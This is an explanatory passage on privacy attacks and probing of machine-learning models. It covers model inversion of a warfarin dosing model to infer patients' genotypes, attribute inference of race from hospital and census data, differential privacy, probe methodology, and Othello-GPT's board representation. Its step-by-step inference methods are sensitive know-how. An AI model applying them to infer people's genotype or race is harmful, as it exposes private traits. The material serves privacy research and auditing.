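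Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the variation in dose is genetic. Each of a person's two copies of the gene VKORC1 has either the letter G or A at one position, so everyone is G/G, A/G or A/A. People with more As generally need less warfarin. A second gene, CYP2C9, also affects the dose.

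An international consortium had collected doses, genotypes and medical details from patients at 21 sites in nine countries. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data from 2,644 of these patients and set aside another 853. The consortium had already released the data without names, so the experiment did not expose anyone. It stood in for similar studies, where researchers often publish the dosing formula but keep the records private.

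### From dose to gene

The attacker in this experiment can run the model on any input. She knows the patient's actual stable dose, how common each value of each field is, and how large the model's errors usually are. In one version she also knows the patient's age, race, height and weight, and in the other she knows every field except the genotypes.

She enters each possible genotype g into the model along with the patient's known fields, and compares the predicted dose f(g) with the real dose y. By Bayes' rule,

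P(g | y) ∝ p(g) × P(y | f(g)),

where p(g) is the genotype's frequency and P(y | f(g)) is how likely the real dose is when the model predicts f(g). She picks the genotype with the largest product. If other fields are missing too, she runs the model on every combination of their values, weights each by its frequency, and adds up the results for each genotype.

In this invented example, a patient needs 20 mg of warfarin a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The fit is scaled so that an exact match scores 1.

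| Genotype | Frequency | Predicted dose | Fit to 20 mg | Frequency × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.40 | 40 mg | 0.135 | 0.054 | 11% |
| A/G | 0.40 | 30 mg | 0.607 | 0.243 | 49% |
| A/A | 0.20 | 20 mg | 1.000 | 0.200 | 40% |

The model predicts the patient's dose exactly if the genotype is A/A, but the attacker chooses A/G because it is twice as common. If she knew that the patient came from a population in which 80% of people are A/A, 18% are A/G and 2% are G/G, the same dose and model would give A/A a probability of 88%. The attack would seem much more successful mainly because A/A is so common in that population. She could guess A/A without looking at the model or the dose and be right 80% of the time.

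Fredrikson and colleagues did not give their attacker this kind of prior. Their algorithm multiplies the frequencies of the separate fields as if the fields were unrelated, because someone who knows only those frequencies should not assume any links. They show that no other method has a lower expected error rate given that limited knowledge. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, object that real fields are often correlated, so the attacker should use the frequency among people who share the patient's known fields. Such correlation matters for VKORC1 because the attacker knows the patient's race, and the A variant is much more common in East Asian populations than in African ones.

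### Accuracy against the baselines

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is right for 36% of patients, while inversion was right for up to 58%. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model directly on the consortium's data to predict genotype, as an estimate of the best possible result. This model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than inversion, but inversion had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve, a measure that gives more credit for recognising rare genotypes.

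The attack failed on CYP2C9. Guessing the most common genotype is right for 75% of patients, and neither inversion nor the direct model beat that, though both did slightly better than chance on the second measure. This is probably partly because CYP2C9 affects the dose less. It predicts about 10% of the variation in dose for this family of drugs, according to *Novel Associations of VKORC1 Variants with Higher Acenocoumarol Requirements*, while *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* puts VKORC1's share for warfarin at about 27%. The prior is also harder to overcome. If one genotype has a frequency of 75% and another 15%, the attacker should choose the rarer one only when the patient's dose is more than five times as likely under the rarer genotype as under the common one.

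The 36% baseline is weak because it ignores everything the attacker knows about the patient. Someone who had never seen the dosing model could still use the patient's race, or know from a textbook that people with A variants need less warfarin. Fredrikson and colleagues did not test an attacker who had only this information. The direct model is the closest comparison, and it outperformed inversion, but building it requires a large set of records that include genotypes.

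Inversion was about 3 points more accurate on VKORC1 for the 2,644 patients used to fit the model than for the 853 others. The researchers found that this gap persisted when they divided the patients in other ways, and they interpreted it as a leak of information about the patients in the training data. But the gap was small, so most of the 22-point gain over guessing would have applied even to a patient who had never joined the study.

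### Inference or disclosure

People disagree about whether that larger part of the gain counts as a privacy violation. Frank McSherry, who co-invented differential privacy, a standard privacy guarantee, argued in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, that it does not. He distinguished between secrets that people can keep by withholding their data and facts that others could infer about them anyway. A patient can keep her record out of the model by staying out of the warfarin study, but the link between VKORC1 and dose is the same with or without her.

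Ten privacy researchers made the same argument in 2021, in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They were answering a paper that had predicted voters' race from surnames, addresses and census statistics, and had found the predictions just as accurate after noise was added to the statistics for privacy. The researchers replied that medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer. The studies did not violate his privacy, and some were done before he was born. The researchers wrote of the race predictions, "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science." *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise criticises measuring privacy loss by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, because this counts any general knowledge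 as a violation.

On the other side, Han and Wang argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual. Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that such an inference is a privacy risk if it makes guesses about a person more accurate, whether or not that person's record was in the data. Jayaraman and Evans agree with Cormode when the population statistics are not already public. They add that the source of the inference makes no difference to the person it harms.

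A patient can protect herself from a model that leaks individual records by refusing to take part in the study. If the model instead reveals a pattern in the population, her refusal achieves nothing, and the only options are to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals. The smoking example also leaves out the fact that the attacker in the warfarin case needs the patient's dose, which her own genes helped to determine. Keeping the dose private would protect her much better than staying out of the study.

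### With and without the model

To find out how much a model helps an attacker, Jayaraman and Evans compared attribute inference with imputation, which fills in missing values from patterns in other records. They used data from Texas hospitals and the US census, not the warfarin data. In the hospital experiment, they trained a neural network on 50,000 records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker knew everything in 10,000 of those records except whether the patient was Hispanic, and had a separate sample of complete records to learn from. She named the 100 patients she thought most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all the patients were Hispanic, so random choice would be right about that often.

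| Complete records the attacker has | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation plus the model's internal neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference. Using only the model's outputs, the attacker did no better than chance. The neurons helped when she had little data of her own. She entered every patient as Hispanic and looked for the ten neurons whose activity best separated the patients who really were Hispanic from the rest. With 50 records, this raised her success rate from 24% to 50%.

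The model had therefore revealed information, but Jayaraman and Evans found little sign that it was about individual records. In an average run, the neurons exposed about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had missed. When they deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 others were exposed for the first time.

They also trained a model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the probability of any result by more than a set factor, e^ε. With ε = 1, the attack using only the neurons was right for 49% of the patients it picked from the training data and 48% of those it picked from outside it. Differential privacy limits the difference between those two figures, but not how far both can rise above chance.

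Fredrikson and colleagues had more success with differential privacy. When ε was 1 or less, the gap between patients inside and outside the training data disappeared, and inversion of the regression model was hardly better than guessing. But the noise also damaged the relation between genes and dose that doctors needed. In simulated clinical trials, using these models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other serious harm by up to 26% compared with the standard fixed starting dose. The warfarin model had far fewer training records than the hospital model, which may be why the noise hid the population pattern only in the warfarin model.

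Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, dispute the imputation baseline. Mehnaz had helped develop one of the attacks that Jayaraman and Evans found weaker than imputation. The new paper points out that an outsider is unlikely to have a sample that matches the training data. In one test on census records, 52% of the people in the training data had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of those in the attacker's sample had it, imputation was less accurate than two attacks on the model's outputs, which were right about 70% of the time. This held whether the sample had 100 records or 5,000. Imputation was more accurate only when the proportion in the sample was close to that in the training data.

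Some people can also be much easier to expose than the average suggests. Kabir and colleagues varied how strongly marital status was correlated with income among men and among women, and the attacks did best on whichever group had the stronger correlation. An attacker can find such groups without knowing anyone's marital status by entering each person once as married and once as single, then looking for groups in which the model's confidence changes most. This makes the practical threat more serious, but it doesn't show that the model leaks individual records, because the attacks succeeded by using a pattern shared by the whole group.

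Testing with and without the model has since become more common, as *DeSIA* (2025) notes in a review of earlier attacks.

### What the model adds

Write S for the patient's genotype, K for everything the attacker knows before she sees the model, including the patient's dose, and M for the model. The information she ends up with is

I(S; K, M) = I(S; K) + I(S; M | K).

I(S; K) is how much the attacker could infer about S without the model. I(S; M | K) is how much the model adds, calculated as her uncertainty about S when she knows K minus her uncertainty when she knows both K and M. An attack's raw accuracy reflects both terms and the prior, which neither term includes.

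Suppose an attacker already knows exactly how genes, dose and the other fields are related in the population. The attacker learns nothing more from the model about a patient who was not in the training data, because the model came entirely from other people's records. The attacker may learn a little more about a patient who was in the data, and the 3-point gap in the warfarin experiment is evidence that this can happen. An attacker who does not know how the fields are related may learn something from the model about any patient, in the data or not.

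In that last case, the information may not be in either the model or the patient's record alone. An attacker who thinks A variants are equally likely to raise or lower the dose learns nothing about the gene from a patient's low dose. From the model she can learn that A variants lower the dose, but nothing about this patient. With both, she has evidence that the patient has an A variant, just as the two loan fields in the earlier example revealed race only in combination. The warfarin model does contain VKORC1 in one sense, since the gene is an input with its own published coefficient, but that coefficient describes how the gene affects the dose, not anyone's genotype.

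The lender's auditor has to make the same subtraction. Suppose she can infer race for 90% of applicants from the credit model, their scores and their neighbourhood codes. If she already knew which racial group is most common in each neighbourhood, she could have reached 90% from the codes alone, so the result is no evidence that the model holds anything more about race. If she learned this from the model, she did gain information from it, but that information is about the city's neighbourhoods and would be just as true if any one applicant had never applied.

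## What a probe's accuracy shows: the part-of-speech experiments

An auditor with access to a credit model's internal numbers would usually look for race by training a probe. Much of what researchers know about interpreting a probe's accuracy comes from a dispute about part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The right tag can depend on the sentence, since "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese".

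Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo has one layer of fixed word vectors and two contextual layers, whose vectors also depend on the surrounding sentence. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English in which linguists gave every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

1. Run ELMo on about 40,000 training sentences and save the vector that one layer computes for each word.
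2. Train a probe to predict each word's tag from its vector alone. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves ELMo's frozen.
3. Measure how often the probe is right on other sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts the scores into probabilities. On ELMo's first contextual layer, it tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

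ELMo may arrange its vectors by part of speech, so that the probe only has to find the boundaries between the categories. Alternatively, the vectors may only identify the words, and the probe may have learned each word's tag from its 950,000 training examples. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without relying on any grammar in the model.

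### Random tags

To find out how much a probe could memorise, Hewitt and Liang replaced the real tags with random ones. They drew one tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be an adjective and "the" always a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

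| Probe of ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger network's high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is a popular way of restraining probes, but it did not help. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

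Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe of this untrained network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for a probe of ELMo's second contextual layer. On random tags, the first probe scored 75.7% and the second scored 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the first probe relied more on recognising words, and the second more on something ELMo had learned.

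One weakness of the control task is that a probe's score on random tags depends partly on how easily it can recognise words from the particular representation. A representation can contain random tags, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper traces this conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random tags.

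The lender's auditor could run the same check by assigning each neighbourhood to a random group. If her probe learns these groups as well as it learns race, it may have memorised a label for each neighbourhood, and its accuracy is poor evidence that the model sorts applicants by race. But an applicant who fears that a thief could infer her race from stolen representations would still have reason to worry, because the thief could train a probe to memorise the same labels.

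*Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard check on probes. Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

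### The argument for the best probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued that a probe estimates I(T;R), the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that learns it.

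Their argument uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a probe gives to the correct tag. A probe that gives the correct tag a probability of ½ loses 1 bit, and one that gives it ¼ loses 2 bits. The average loss of any probe equals H(T|R) plus a shortfall, which is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. It follows that

H(T) − average log loss ≤ I(T;R).

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the closest one, so deliberately weakening a probe can only make the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people learn vocabulary largely by memorising it.

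Pimentel and colleagues then used the same theory to question probing itself. They assumed that BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, gives every word in every sentence its own vector. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for decoder-only models. If the assumption holds for BERT, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe of BERT would then measure how far English sentences determine their part-of-speech tags and reveal nothing about BERT.

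The researchers' own experiment showed that real probes are not perfect. In eleven languages, they compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which stay the same for a word whatever sentence it appears in. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the best.

| Language | Uncertainty about the tag | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | BERT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
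| Korean | 3.04 bits | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 bits | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Turkish | 3.03 bits | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. According to Pimentel and colleagues' theory, the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore its fastText vector. In Turkish, the BERT probe must have fallen further short of perfection than the fastText probe. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in such a comparison is the difference between the two shortfalls, so it is small only when both probes fit about equally well. The Turkish figure reflects what a network can learn from 38,000 words more than it reflects mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

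### How briefly one can describe the tags

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a text, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe. If he and Alice shared one, the number of bits she needed for each tag would be the probe's log loss on that tag, so a tag to which the probe gives a high probability would take almost no bits.

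In the version called the online code, Alice sends Bob the first 0.1% of the tags without any probe. They then both train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch. After each batch, they retrain on all the tags sent so far, until Bob has the full set. The total number of bits sent is small if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

An invented lender shows what this adds to mutual information. It has 10,000 applicants in 100 neighbourhoods, and everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to the same one of two equally common racial groups. Sending every applicant's race without a probe takes 10,000 bits. If the neighbourhoods are numbered arbitrarily, Bob can't predict the race of the first applicant from each neighbourhood, so Alice needs about 100 bits, one per neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods 1 to 50 belong to one group and 51 to 100 to the other, she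 needs fewer than ten bits to send the cut-off and which group is below it. Under both numberings, the neighbourhood number determines race, and a good enough probe would eventually predict it perfectly.

Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
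|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's random tag is the same in every sentence, while its real tag sometimes changes. But the random tags took 75% more bits to send, because the probe had to learn them word by word.

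A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights, ranked the layers in the same order. It also removed hidden units that saved fewer bits than they took to send. The probe of the first contextual layer started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The contextual layer with the higher accuracy changed with the random seed used in training, but the first contextual layer always had the shorter code. Code lengths still depend on the kind of probe and the amount of data, so they are comparable only when both are the same.

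### Information that a given predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of predictor part of the definition of information. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, each of which turns X into probabilities for Y. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve with X,

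I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that a rule in V can reach without X. Subtracting the lowest loss that a rule in V can reach with X gives I_V, the usable information, also called V-information. If V includes every possible rule, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information.

A simple test uses the two loan fields A and B, each coded 0 or 1, that reveal race only in combination, with S = A XOR B. A logistic regression turns the score w₀ + w₁A + w₂B into a probability. No choice of weights brings its average loss below 1 bit, which is the loss from giving both groups a probability of ½. The loss on the combination that a linear cut-off gets wrong is always large enough to cancel the gain on the other three, so the usable information is 0 bits.

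Now let the regression use the product AB as well. The expression A + B − 2AB equals 1 when the fields differ and 0 when they agree, so the score

w(A + B − 2AB − ½)

is positive for one group and negative for the other. As w grows, the loss approaches zero and the usable information reaches 1 bit.

The same example shows how processing can raise usable information. Suppose one layer of the lender's model receives A and B and passes on A, B and their product AB. The mutual information with race is 1 bit before and after the layer. For a logistic regression, usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, because the layer has done a multiplication that the regression cannot. The data processing inequality holds for mutual information because mutual information places no limit on the predictor, which could do any such processing itself.

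In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this difference to answer Pimentel and colleagues, who had concluded that probing for grammar might not make sense. If every sentence had its own number, that number would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but BERT's vectors would be far more useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that probing shouldn't aim to measure mutual information. Their answer is more convincing for trained networks, because the later layers can perform only certain kinds of computation on what they receive.

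An average in bits combines very different cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which can be negative. In the example where a neighbourhood code matches race for 90% of applicants, a predictor using the code assigns 90% probability to the group it indicates, compared with 50% without the code. The code provides log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits for applicants whose group it indicates correctly, and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits for the other 10%. The average is the familiar 0.531 bits.

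Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the estimation error that usually falls by about half when the number of examples quadruples. The limit is larger for more flexible families of predictors because they can fit accidental patterns in a small sample.

Changing the family of predictors can reverse a finding that an attribute is hidden. Xu and colleagues trained features to reveal little about a protected attribute to a predictor that compares each person with similar people in the training data. A small neural network could still predict the attribute from those features with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three datasets used in fairness research, each kind of predictor usually extracted the least information from features designed to hide the attribute from that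 kind.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. The usual method is to train one probe on the representation alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the baseline score from the representation score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can mislead. Suppose the baseline is the word itself, and a representation contains exactly the facts about part of speech that the word leaves open. Since most words are unambiguous, the probe on the representation would score lower than the probe on the word, and the representation would appear to contain nothing new.

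Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One sees B alone and the other sees B together with the representation R. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

If field A is the baseline and field B is the representation, subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's gives zero, because neither field alone predicts race. Conditional probing gives 1 bit if the probe family allows a product term, but 0 bits with plain logistic regression.

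Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to test how much ELMo's two contextual layers add to its word vectors. By ordinary subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the gap between the layers under subtraction arose because information about the word itself was harder to read from the second layer. The pattern was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Ordinary subtraction suggested that information about part of speech faded in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers.

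In the lender example, B could be the neighbourhood code. A conditional probe would measure how much more a predictor that already has the code can learn about race from the model's internal numbers.

### Predicting the representation from features

A high probe score can also mislead readers about how much of a representation a feature accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) studied wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each task, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after adjusting for how common each answer was. These scores are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

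Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the numbers in the representation from known features such as the speaker, the speech sound and the pitch. They measured the share of the variance that the regression left unexplained, then removed one group of features, refitted the regression and recorded how much that share rose. In the standard model, removing the speech sounds raised the unexplained share more than removing the speaker did, although the speaker had been easier to decode.

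In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, the difference was larger. Removing speaker identity from the regression left nearly all the variance in the top layers unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe could decode speech sounds from those layers more accurately than always guessing the most common one. The method also bears on the grammar dispute. In BERT, removing grammatical features made the prediction worse even when the regression still had information about each word, so the words alone did not account for all the grammatical structure.

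These results depend on how researchers code the features, and a linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships. A probe can also recover a protected attribute that explains little of the variance. If one entry in a 1,000-entry vector records race and the other 999 vary just as much for unrelated reasons, race explains 0.1% of the variance, but a linear probe can still recover it perfectly.

### Recorded race in hospital notes

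Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, probed for race in a language model that summarises hospital notes. A hospital might keep one vector per note for searching or monitoring, and give more people access to the vectors than to the notes. Liu and colleagues tested two such vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: the state at the last position in the prompt and the average of the states at all positions. The prompt contained the note but not the hospital's race field. They sorted the recorded races into five groups and used equal numbers from each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They trained the probes on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500.

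Probes predicted race correctly about 23% of the time from the last state and about 32% from the average. Liu and colleagues then trained the model to write summaries while making race harder to predict from the last state. On that state, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell to 20.3% and that of a small neural network to 20.6%, both consistent with guessing. On the average, the logistic regression still reached about 32%. The protection of the last state also didn't last, as the neural network was back at 22.8% after 800 more training steps.

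Under the conditions of the injectivity theorem, the last state still contains everything that the note reveals about recorded race, including whatever the probes read from the average. The result for that state therefore does not mean that the model had erased race from it. The training made this information harder for two kinds of probe to use. The probes also do not show whether the model uses race when it writes a summary.

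The 32% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A text classifier given summaries written by the hospital's own doctors predicted recorded race correctly 29.8% of the time. The language model was given different text, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the hospital's writing clearly contained clues to race before any model processed it.

### What an audit has to report

The lender's auditor should name the family of predictors she used, because a representation can hold a full bit of information about race even when a logistic regression predicts race from it no better than chance. Trying a more flexible probe as well is a useful check, though Liu and colleagues found that more flexible probes don't always score higher.

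The auditor also has to give the number of examples. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) trained probes of molecular models on progressively larger samples and estimated the information available at each size. With a similar curve, she could tell whether her probe had stopped improving or would improve with more data.

Her result applies to a particular population. In Liu and colleagues' full set of notes, 72% of the records were of White patients, so someone who always guessed "White" would be right far more often than the probes were on the balanced test. The choice of test cases matters too. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*) probed language models for features such as whether a character in a story had acted intentionally. They trained their probes on seven types of story and tested them on an eighth,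 so that memorising familiar plots would not help. The auditor could likewise test her probe on neighbourhoods it had never seen, where a probe that had only memorised a table of neighbourhoods would do no better than guessing.

Finally, she needs baselines that match her question. She can use the other loan fields to measure what someone could infer without the model, and an untrained copy of the model to measure how much the training contributed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that some untrained models contained as much readable information about certain chemical properties as trained ones.

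A hypothetical finding that meets these requirements is that, among last year's applicants in one city, a logistic regression trained on 20,000 files could extract 0.06 bits of information about recorded race from the model beyond what it could extract from the neighbourhood code. The figure for the same model could be higher with a larger sample or a more flexible probe, and could differ in a city with less segregated neighbourhoods.

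## The Othello model and the choice of a feature's name

An auditor who probes for race must choose how to label each applicant, and the labels can determine what she finds. The best-known example comes from a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first concluded that linear probes could not recover the board from the model's hidden states. When researchers later renamed the contents of the squares, the probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

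In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a given square can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves so far, with one token for each square, and its only task was to predict the next move. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that C5 is next to C6, or that discs have colours. Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. Memorising games does not fully explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues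 left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probe, a network with one hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the model, nonlinear probes got at least 25% wrong, so the probes were not just computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way."

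They then tested whether the model uses this information. They picked a square, adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc there, and let the model finish its computation. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

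Nanda's 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. The pattern is much simpler when discs are described relative to the player about to move, because the neuron then responds to the same arrangement on every move, with D1 belonging to one player and E2 to the other. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore labels a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

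| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy | Errors after changing a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% | not reported |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |

The average was 2.72 errors without an intervention. The intervention was also simpler than the earlier one. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's vector for "mine" to the hidden state at each layer. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

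Nanda reports that, before the result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had thought the representation really was nonlinear.

### Why the colour probe failed

For a square with a disc on it, let C be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let T be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let R be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then

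R = C × T and C = R × T.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can therefore convert either label into the other.

Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at E6. White's move turns the disc at E5 white but leaves the one at C5 black.

| Position | Disc at C5 | To move | C | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After White plays E6 | Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |

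The disc hasn't changed, but R has changed sign. If the hidden state holds R, a linear probe for black classifies the disc as black when wR + b is positive. The probe is right in both positions only if b − w and b + w are both positive. But a white disc at C5 would give the same two values of R in the opposite order, so this probe would classify it as black too.

Even with the turn as a separate input, a linear probe cannot get colour right for all four combinations of R and T. Colour depends on whether R and T match, just as race depended on whether the loan fields A and B matched. A nonlinear probe can combine R and T, and Nanda conjectures that Li and colleagues' probe did this.

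Nanda also found that a linear probe for colour works almost perfectly if it is trained only on odd-numbered moves or only on even-numbered ones. Within either set T is constant, so colour and "mine" differ at most by a sign. (The move number gives the turn unless a player has had to pass.)

The failed probes' accuracy of 75% to 80% came mostly from recognising empty squares. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 53 + 23.5 = 76.5% of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) made a similar comparison with a predictor that didn't use the model's hidden states. It was given who had played on each square and when, but never flipped a disc, and it got 80% of squares right. Garg's linear colour probe of the model got 74.5% right, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got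 98.6%.

The hidden state holds the same information under either label, provided that it also determines the turn. Once the state Z fixes T, any uncertainty about C is also uncertainty about R, so

H(C|Z) = H(R|Z).

A state that held R but nothing about the turn would contain 0 bits about colour if both players' turns and both colours were equally common. The actual model's state did contain information about colour, which nonlinear probes could decode. Colour looked absent only when researchers used it as the label for a linear probe.

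### Other descriptions of the same board

Later work supports the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two sets of labels layer by layer and reached 99.5% accuracy with "mine" and "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the board layout.

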